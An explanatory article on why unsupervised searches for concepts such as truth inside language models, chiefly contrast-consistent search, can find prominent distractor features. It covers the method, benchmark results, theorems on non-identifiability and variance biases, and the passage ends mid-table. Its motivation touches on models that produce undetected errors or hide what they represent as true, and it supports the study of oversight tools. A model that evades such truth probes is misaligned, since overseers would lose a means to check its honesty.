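# Why unsupervised searches for a concept inside a model can find the most prominent feature instead

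## How can a concept be sought in a model without labels?

An unsupervised concept search tries to locate a property, such as the truth of a statement, in the numbers a neural network computes internally, without using examples marked with the right answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tried several such searches on film reviews. The searches separated favourable from unfavourable reviews when the texts contained only the reviews. When each text also included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, the searches separated the texts by Alice's opinion rather than the review's.

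In this experiment, the target concept, the property a researcher intends to find, was the sentiment of the review. Alice's opinion was a distractor, a feature other than the target concept that the search may find instead. Without labels, nobody can measure agreement with the target concept directly, so the search optimises a proxy criterion, a substitute measure that the researcher expects the target concept to satisfy. The search can go wrong when a distractor also satisfies this criterion.

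### Activations, directions and variance

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. One can picture an activation with *d* entries (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, thousands in larger models) as a point in a space of *d* dimensions, with different texts at different points.

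A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in this space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman", so a single vector can represent the change from male to female. If features are directions, how far an activation lies along a direction measures how strongly that feature is present. One activation can hold many features at once because every point lies some distance along thousands of directions, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

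This is a working assumption with known exceptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The choice of feature also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and co-workers on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier that predicted from the activations whether a disc was black or white was only 62 to 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". The network did encode the board, but in different categories from the ones the researchers had started with, and the same could be true of any concept sought inside a network.

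The classifier in that experiment was a probe, a small model trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe consists of a direction θ and an offset *b*. It multiplies each entry of the activation φ by the matching entry of θ, adds everything up together with *b*, and squeezes the result through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

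p = σ(θ·φ + b)

Training with labels is routine and consists of adjusting θ and *b* until the outputs match the labels. An unsupervised search needs another way to choose θ from all the directions in the space.

The simplest candidate is variance. Projecting every activation in a data set onto one direction gives a single number for each text, and the variance measures how widely those numbers spread around their average. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction with the greatest variance, called the first principal component. For example, a set of texts might vary in only two unrelated features, at right angles to each other. If one feature moves the activation three units to either side of the average and the other moves it one unit, the variances are 9 and 1. The first principal component is then the direction of the larger feature, regardless of what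 either feature means. Variance along a feature's direction is thus a natural measure of its salience, or how prominent the feature is in a given set of activations. Salience depends on the data as well as the network. If all the texts share one sentiment, there is no variance along the sentiment direction, even if the network represents sentiment well.

### Why labels may be missing or wrong

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrast-consistent search, gives a reason to search without labels. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A model trained to produce text that people rate highly may learn to produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Both problems come from the training objective, so making the model more capable may not fix them, and human supervision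 becomes less reliable as the subject matter gets harder.

Later work has found some evidence for this worry. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on erroneous human labels can make a model worse, and that training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The paper distinguishes two responses. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on easy examples, which people can label correctly, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get a model's best answers on a task with no correct labels at all, and the searches discussed here are one way to do it.

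A second reason to search without labels is that a researcher may want to know what a model internally represents as true. This can differ from what is true and from what people believe, so human labels may not match it. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) count it as an advantage of label-free probes that they don't assume the model's truth values agree with those of human annotators. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the wider problem of finding out what a model represents, even where nobody can check it.

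### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes its proxy criterion from logic. Exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is the correct answer to a clear-cut question, so a probe that reads truth from activations should give opposite verdicts on the two answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned in the other direction, searching for a probe that gives opposite verdicts and hoping that it reads truth.

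The researcher starts with a list of yes–no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, two versions of the same input with different answers attached. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is written x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No" is written x⁻. One version is true and the other false, but no one needs to know which. For sentiment, the attached answers can be "Positive" and "Negative". A feature whose value differs between the two versions is called a contrastive feature. Truth is contrastive because it changes with the answer, but the question's topic is not, because it is the same in both versions.

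The researcher then runs each text through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and records an activation. This gives two activations per question, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). Burns and colleagues mostly used the activation at the last token in the last layer.

These two differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could satisfy the logic perfectly by reading off the last word. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues centred the two groups separately. They computed the average activation μ⁺ over all the "Yes" texts and subtracted it from each of them, then did the same with μ⁻ for the "No" texts:

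φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

They also rescaled the activations, a step they considered less essential.

In a simplified picture, each activation is the sum of three parts: one that both members of the pair share, one that comes from the final word, and one that comes from truth, equal to +τ for a true text and −τ for a false one. The word "Yes" contributes the same amount to every "Yes" text, so subtracting the average of those texts removes it. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the truth parts cancel in the average, so the subtraction leaves them unchanged. The search can then use the difference between the two members of a pair, which is +2τ where "Yes" is right and −2τ where "No" is right.

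The cancellation depends on how evenly the correct answers are split between "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" is right for 90% of the questions, the group averages contain much of τ, and subtracting them cuts the variance of the differences along the truth direction to 36% of what it was. If "Yes" is always right, the signal vanishes. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their data sets, which takes some knowledge of the labels, so the method was not tested entirely without supervision. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raised this objection in 2023 and reported that imbalance can make the method fail.

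Subtraction also removes only what the final word contributes equally to every text, so any other difference within the pairs remains. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that centring removes the most salient difference between the members of a pair, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge.

Next comes the probe itself, a linear one with a sigmoid, applied to the centred activations. Its output p(x⁺) is supposed to be the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p(x⁻) the probability that the "No" text is true. Two losses, averaged over all pairs, stand in for the missing labels:

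consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero, so it pushes the probe to rule out one of the two answers. Training searches for the θ and *b* that minimize the sum of the two losses.

If the probe assigns 0.9 and 0.2 to a pair, the probabilities add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is [0.9 − 0.8]² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Both losses are needed because a useless probe can reduce either one to 0. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has a consistency loss of 0, but its confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25. A probe that answers 0 to everything has a confidence loss of 0, but its consistency loss is [0 − 1]² = 1.

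| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The confidence loss also has a flaw, which Farquhar and colleagues fixed. It rewards low probabilities but not high ones. The pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) are both 0.1 away from summing to one, yet the first has a total loss of 0.05 and the second 0.02. The fixed version takes the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) before squaring, which gives both pairs a total loss of 0.02. The flaw does not explain why searches find distractors, since Farquhar and colleagues still found them using the fixed loss.

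Because the outcome depends on where θ starts, Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. That choice needs no labels either. To answer a new question, the trained probe produces both probabilities, and the final score is the average of the two estimates for "Yes":

½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

For the pair with 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A score above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

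### Which end of the direction means "true"?

It counts as "Yes" only if the probe points the right way round. The last row of the table is the first row with the two probabilities swapped. Its score is 0.15, which gives the opposite answer, but its loss is the same. Reversing θ turns one probe into the other, so even a search that finds the perfect truth direction only sorts the questions into two groups, and the loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes".

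In evaluations, researchers use labels to choose between the two possible readings of a probe's output. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both readings and reported the higher accuracy, which therefore cannot fall below 50%. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues similarly chose the reading with the higher AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The labels are used only to make one binary choice for a whole data set, and in many applications a single question with a known answer might be enough. Still, a probe with the wrong sign gets nearly everything backwards, so a procedure meant for questions that nobody can answer needs some way to choose the sign.

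Burns and colleagues proposed a way to tell which pile holds the true statements, again using logic. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Seven is an even number" in different piles. If the piles correspond to truth, one statement is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The joined statements are then fed to the model, and the pile where the "or" statement lands is the true one. This works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements as well as that of simple ones. Burns and colleagues offered the method as possible in principle and did not use it for their results. A follow-up paper, *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023), did use conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

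### Two simpler rivals

In CCS, building the contrast pairs and removing the effect of the final word may contribute more to finding truth than the losses do. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical, but one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the difference that remains between them. If so, looking for the direction of greatest variance in these differences should be enough to find it.

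PCA on contrast differences, which Burns and colleagues called CRC-TPC, takes the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) for each question, computes the first principal component of these differences, and uses that direction as the probe. It puts questions with a projection above zero in one group and the rest in another. The method uses no probabilities and has no explicit consistency requirement. Like CCS, it does not determine the sign of the direction.

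K-means clustering sorts the data points into groups instead of looking for a direction. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed much like PCA in all their experiments.

### What Burns and colleagues found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models that are several generations old: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. The ten data sets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of texts, inference from one sentence to another, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from nearly every set, trained the probe on 60% of them without labels, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with about nine wordings of the prompt.

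"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other ways of getting answers. The first, zero-shot prompting, puts the question to the model and takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. A calibrated version shifts the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side, which helps because models often lean towards one answer. Like CCS, it benefits from balanced data. The second method was an ordinary probe trained with labels on the same activations, used as a ceiling for the accuracy expected of a label-free probe.

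| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA on contrast differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Labelled probe | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

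CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on five models, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of zero-shot prompting.

It was surprising that a probe without labels could match the model's own answers at all, and this matters more than the four-point lead. The gain is 12.7 points on T5 but averages just under two points over the other four models, and on RoBERTa CCS does worse than prompting. The labelled probe beats CCS by 12.5 points, which shows that the activations contained a good deal more information about the right answers than CCS extracted. PCA on contrast differences, which uses no consistency loss, comes within 1.1 points of CCS. Burns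 and colleagues took this last result as a good sign, concluding that truth is often a salient feature that is easy to find and sometimes recoverable from a handful of pairs. The result can also be read as a warning, since a search that succeeds because its target is salient has no obvious protection against finding a more salient feature instead.

A probe could also score high on a benchmark merely by recovering the answer the model was going to give anyway. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a misleading prefix before each question, made up of other questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then continue with wrong answers, but whatever it represents about the actual question might stay intact. The results for UnifiedQA fit this prediction. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while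 CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The two figures are striking, but they come from one model. Most of the others were robust to the prefix, so there was little damage for CCS to resist. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that the prefix may have thrown the model off because it was odd, not because it contained falsehoods. CCS's robustness also depends on which part of the model supplies the activations. The robust result comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers. The test does show that a direction in the activations can track the right answer while the output gets worse. It didn't involve a model that was lying, which Burns and colleagues listed as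 a limitation.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports two other tests that address the same doubt. The first used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanked-out words, and moved the label to the middle of the text, so the output at the final token should have little to do with it. CCS still reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for predictions from the model's outputs. The second test trained the probe on one data set and tested it on the rest. A probe trained only on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the data sets, slightly better than probes trained on each set separately. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS picks up some quirk of each data set, and it is the paper's best evidence that the direction is related to correctness in general.

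Reruns on later models give a more mixed picture. Schouten and Bloem applied CCS to Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, with nine data sets and thirty random starting points for each. Reading from the answer token, accuracy was 99% or more on simple statements about numerical comparisons, translations and the locations of cities. On two sets that Burns and colleagues had also used, RTE (inference between sentences) and COPA (causes and effects), it was 54% and 59%. On some of the others it depended heavily on the starting point. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and compared CCS with labelled probes by AUROC:

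| Model | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On the two larger models, CCS recovers most of what a labelled probe finds. On the small ones it recovers very little, even though the labelled probe shows that they contain the information. None of these is a current frontier model. Label-free methods are also no longer limited to probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels on three tasks, including TruthfulQA. The algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, so, like CCS, it looks for a kind of coherence instead of agreement with the truth.

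### The premise

A low loss can count as a sign of truth only if the activations contain a direction that separates true inputs from false ones. This requires that the model can judge whether an input is true and does so while reading it. Burns and colleagues stated this condition and admitted that nobody knows exactly when it holds. In their experiments, the labelled probe offers a check, since it could not have reached 83.7% accuracy without such a direction or something close to it.

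The other condition is the method's starting premise, that truth satisfies consistency properties which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If that is right, a probe with a low loss could be detecting few things besides truth, and minimising the loss is nearly as good as having labels. Burns and colleagues neither counted such features nor argued that they are rare. High benchmark accuracy shows that the search found something close to truth on those data sets, but perhaps only because the data contained no alternative salient enough to be found instead. As Schouten and Bloem point out, one would expect the consistency property of any binary variable, so the number of alternatives depends on how many other features take opposite values in the two texts of a pair.

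## Does the search criterion fit only the intended concept?

CCS assumes that few features besides truth have the consistency it tests for. If many do, a low loss is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. The question is whether the data and the criterion together determine a single answer, a property called identifiability. The equation x + y = 10 does not determine x, however precisely the total is known. Adding a second equation, x − y = 4, gives x = 7. When identifiability fails, more data of the same kind cannot help, because another condition is needed.

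In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) formally define identifiability for models that consist of a distribution of hidden concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. A model is identifiable within a set of permitted models if every other permitted model that produces the same distribution of activations is equivalent to it. Researchers choose what counts as equivalent, and they usually accept solutions that differ only in the order or scale of the concepts. The sign of the probe in CCS is a nearly as harmless ambiguity, since a single labelled question might settle it. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss leaves far more than the sign undetermined.

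### Any labelling can have zero loss

Their first theorem concerns an arbitrary rule *h* that assigns 1 ("Yes") or 0 ("No") to each question. The rule could give the right answers, or it could record the results of coin tosses. Now take the probe that outputs

p(x⁺) = h  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, and its answers are exactly *h*. The proof only requires putting these values into the formulas:

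consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

score = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The second line holds because *h* is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0.

Suppose four questions have the true answers 1, 0, 1, 0, and an arbitrary rule gives 1 to the first two and 0 to the last two.

| Question | True answer | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Arbitrary label | Arbitrary probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of either probe |
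|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is seven even? | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is ice hot? | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The arbitrary probe gets half of the answers wrong, but its loss is as low as the truth probe's. A probe matching any of the 16 ways of labelling four questions would have the same loss, as would a probe matching any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of labelling a thousand.

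This is because the loss only compares the two members of a pair with each other. It requires the probe to label one true and the other false, but it doesn't connect the answer to one question with the answer to another. The sign ambiguity lets a probe reverse all its answers at once without changing the loss, and the theorem shows that it could also reverse its answer to any single question.

### Probes with a loss above zero

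The second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because the sigmoid function only approaches these values. For any CCS probe, whatever its loss, and any labelling *g*, there is another probe with the same loss that answers according to *g*, so the small loss that remains in practice does not favour truth over other labellings.

To build it, Farquhar and colleagues use a continuous version of "exclusive or", the logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

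a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

When *b* is 0 this equals *a*, and when *b* is 1 it equals 1 − *a*. So *b* works as a switch that either leaves a probability alone or flips it. Let *f* be the original probe's answer to a question, 1 or 0. The new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ (f ⊕ g)

for both members of the pair. The expression f ⊕ g is 1 where the original answer differs from the desired one, so the new probe flips both probabilities on those questions and leaves the others unchanged.

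Flipping both probabilities does not change the consistency loss, because it only reverses the sign of the difference between their sum and one, and the loss squares that difference. It does change the original confidence loss, which rewards only low probabilities. With that loss, a probe forced to give the same output to every text would do best at 0.4, although nothing about the problem favours 0.4 over 0.6. The theorem therefore uses the fixed version of the loss, which treats high and low probabilities alike. This version uses the smallest of four numbers, and flipping only rearranges them.

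For example, a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a pair. Its score is 0.85, which counts as "Yes", so *f* is 1. The desired answer is "No", so *g* is 0 and f ⊕ g is 1. The new probe gives 0.9 ⊕ 1 = 0.1 and 0.2 ⊕ 1 = 0.8.

| | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Symmetric confidence loss | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| New probe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

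Under the original loss, the totals would have been 0.05 and 0.02, so the theorem would have failed, but only because that loss favours low probabilities, a bias unrelated to truth.

Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss. This can rule out failed training runs, but the second theorem implies that it can't distinguish a truth probe from an equally confident and consistent probe for something else.

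### Can a linear probe express the alternatives?

Both theorems prove that certain functions exist, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. The probe in the first theorem could be a lookup table with a separate entry for each question, whereas a linear probe must compute all its answers from one direction and one offset.

The criterion may rule out very little on the training questions. Schouten and Bloem point out that probing data sets often contain fewer examples than an activation has entries. With 600 contrast pairs and activations of 4,096 entries, a linear probe has more adjustable numbers than texts to fit, so it can usually reproduce even a random labelling. But a random labelling doesn't extend to new questions. Other properties that the network represents in the same direction across many texts are more worrying, because a probe that reads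 one of them would also behave consistently on questions outside the training set.

Even then, a probe could not get a low loss by simply reading Alice's opinion of a film. Her opinion is the same in both members of a contrast pair, so the probe would give both the same output and have a consistency loss near 1. It must instead read whether the attached answer matches her opinion. A linear probe cannot compute this if the opinion and the answer each have only their own direction. Write the opinion as *s* and the answer as *t*, each +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The probe's sum before the sigmoid is then *as* + *bt* + *c*, for some *a*, *b* and *c*. This sum must be positive in the two cases where *s* and *t* match, and adding those cases gives 2*c* > 0. It must be negative in the two cases where they differ, and adding those gives 2*c* < 0. These contradict each other, so the activations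 need a third direction that represents the match itself.

Readers raised this difficulty under an AI Alignment Forum post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. One found it hard to believe that language models generally represent such combinations linearly. If they did, a classifier trained to detect one feature while a second was held fixed should fall to about 50% accuracy when the second changed, because it would rely equally on the feature and the match, and the match would now indicate the opposite answer. This usually doesn't happen. A co-author replied that such a classifier would keep its accuracy because it would rely mostly on the feature itself, which tends to be more prominent than the match. In CCS, by contrast, centring removes the direction of the attached answer and leaves the match. The co-author added that plots made during the project but left out of the paper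 had shown such directions, but did not claim that they occur everywhere. The reply also pointed out that truth has the same form. "Positive" is the right answer to a review when it matches the review's sentiment, so CCS can only succeed if the network represents a match of this kind. Centring the activations further to remove Alice's match might therefore remove truth as well.

Schouten and Bloem found linear alternatives to truth in unmodified data. Adding the two centred activations of a pair cancels a contrastive feature, so their method looks for directions along which these sums have low variance relative to the activations themselves. It returns a ranked list of perpendicular directions. On Amazon reviews, one direction in Llama-2-7b stood out. On COPA, where the task is to choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, two did. The top one appeared to track whether the chosen option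 was pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, the option where the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the one where they were gracious scored −2.3. The second direction tracked truth with an accuracy of 70%, slightly above the 68% of the best CCS run. The interpretation of the top direction is based only on the most extreme examples, but it explains why CCS did little better than guessing on this data set. CCS was also least reliable on the data sets where no single direction stood out.

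The probe a search finds therefore depends on the search's inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others when several fit the criterion equally well. These biases come from the form of the probe, the data, the wording of the prompt, the network and the optimiser, and they include a preference for directions of high variance. Probes trained with labels also depend on such biases on new questions, but the labels at least fix the answers on the training set. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that any success of CCS is an empirical fact about inductive biases and does not follow from the loss. They added that anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge and little else bears the burden of proof.

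### An impossibility result for disentanglement

Researchers had met a similar problem earlier with images. A picture might depend on a few independent factors, such as the shape, colour and position of an object. A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor, so changing only the colour changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from the pictures alone, without assumptions about both the model and the data.

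The core of the argument is a rotation. Let two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after a rotation by 45 degrees. The rotated coordinates are

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normal with variance 1, but each mixes z₁ and z₂. If one process makes pictures from z₁ and z₂, a second could start from u₁ and u₂, rotate them back to z₁ and z₂, and produce the same distribution of pictures. The pictures alone therefore don't determine which process made them. If a representation learned from them separates z₁ from z₂, it mixes u₁ with u₂.

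For factors with other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each factor separately into a normal one, rotate the result, and undo the conversion. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all of the old ones. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many such sets of factors.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to identify good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, stresses that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. Assumptions about the model narrow down the solutions, but finding the right ones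 also requires assumptions about the data.

Farquhar and colleagues call their result analogous to the rotation argument, but that argument applies to every method that uses only the observations, while the CCS theorems concern one loss. With contrast pairs, the researcher also knows that the two texts differ in the attached answer, which is information that a plain collection of pictures lacks. The rotation argument therefore does not show that truth is impossible to identify from contrast pairs, though it does show why a better optimiser would not be enough.

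### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Squires and Ravikumar show how assumptions can remove the ambiguity step by step. If activations are a linear mixture of the concepts, the only alternatives left are other linear mixtures. If the concepts are also independent, with equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain. If, in addition, at most one concept follows a normal distribution, the original concepts are identifiable apart from trivial changes such as their order. For instance, two independent concepts spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a point at the far right must have a height near zero, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Locatello's construction still works for such concepts, but it bends the square, which the linearity assumption rules out.

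Sparsity can also identify the concepts, even when there are more concepts than entries in an activation. Suppose at most *s* concepts are active at once, and each contributes along its own direction. If two different sets of concepts produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*s* directions that cancels to zero. The "spark condition" rules this out by requiring every set of 2*s* directions to be linearly independent. With suitable variety in the concepts, this identifies them up to order and scale. Ordinary sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for extracting concepts, assume sparsity but do not enforce the spark condition, so they lack this guarantee. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) show that sparsity and the spark condition also make it possible to recover individual hidden variables, instead of mixtures of them, in networks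 trained with labels.

Other results replace assumptions about the mixture with extra information. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, allow the mixture to be nonlinear but require observations from several labelled classes, such as sharks and turtles. For each concept there must be a group of classes in which only one class has it, while every other class-related concept occurs somewhere in the rest of the group. This condition and some technical ones are enough to identify each of these concepts up to order and a rescaling of its values. The condition fails for dog breeds that all share the same features, such as barking and fur. If it holds only partly, comparing two classes can still separate what is unique to one from what belongs to the other.

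Labels do not always identify individual concept directions either. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning (2026)* analyses tasks whose labels depend on the same few concept directions in different proportions. If the tasks vary enough, their labels determine the space that these directions span, but not the individual directions within it. The average product of input and label across all the tasks is not enough to recover even that space, because the contributions of different tasks cancel.

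For contrast pairs, the most relevant requirement is that truth varies separately from the other features the search could find. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that no method, with or without labels, can separate two completely correlated concepts unless it makes further assumptions. In theory, a few examples where one concept changes without the other can be enough. The paper also cites a proof that sparse representations of shifts between concepts are identifiable. This is encouraging because the difference between two paired activations is such a shift. But a given set of pairs may not meet the conditions, and the COPA pairs show how easily a second feature can change along with the answer.

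Even a full guarantee of identifiability would not single out truth. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes identifiability as fixing a class of equivalent internal structures, not a unique set of concepts. The order of the concepts is usually left open, so a search could return a list of cleanly separated features without showing which one is truth. One can try to name the features afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that this works only if the search has separated the concepts correctly. For example, if a network that reads handwritten digits has only shuffled their names, so that it calls every 4 an 8, a few labels can undo the mix-up. But relabelling cannot separate two digits that the network has given the same name. Similarly, a labelled question can correct a CCS probe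 that has truth backwards, but it cannot turn a probe for Alice's opinion into a probe for truth.

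## Why does the search settle on the most prominent feature?

Many features can satisfy the CCS loss, and which of them a trained probe reads depends largely on variance. A probe can give confident outputs only if the activations lie far from their average along its direction, and this holds best for the most salient features. PCA on contrast differences selects for variance explicitly, while CCS does so less visibly, through its confidence loss.

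### What a large variance rewards

Choose a direction and project the centred activations of each pair onto it. Call the resulting numbers X for the "Yes" text and Y for the "No" text. PCA on contrast differences looks for the direction in which X − Y has the greatest variance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* expands this variance, with E standing for the average over all pairs:

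Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

The last term is zero because centring makes both averages zero. The first two terms grow as the projections move away from zero in either direction, so they reward confidence. The third, −2E[XY], is positive when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, so it rewards consistency. PCA therefore includes versions of both ideas behind CCS, although it doesn't use probabilities.

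The variance adds the two parts together, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other:

| Projections of the two texts | Confidence part | Consistency part | Variance of X − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1, or −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both 1, or both −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 and −3, or −3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Each 3 or −3, independently | 18 | 0 | 18 |

PCA would choose the direction in the last row, on which the two texts have unrelated values, over the perfectly consistent direction in the first row, because the last-row direction has three times the spread and more than four times the variance.

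Something like this seems to happen in real activations. Schouten and Bloem used each of the first five principal components of the differences as a classifier on Llama-2-7b. When they read the activations at the answer token, the first component was 94 to 100% accurate on the three data sets below. When they read them one token later, at the full stop, it did little better than guessing, and truth turned up in a lower component:

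| Data set (full stop) | First component | Best of the first five | CCS, median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| City locations | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |

They suggest that the first component probably has high variance overall, whether or not it is contrastive. CCS still found truth in all three cases, so its consistency loss can matter, but on most data it matters less than the other loss.

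### The hidden job of the confidence loss

To see what each loss contributes, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of them. They used activations at the answer token, thirty random starting points, and five data sets on which ordinary CCS works well. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Data set | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
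| Translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| City locations | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

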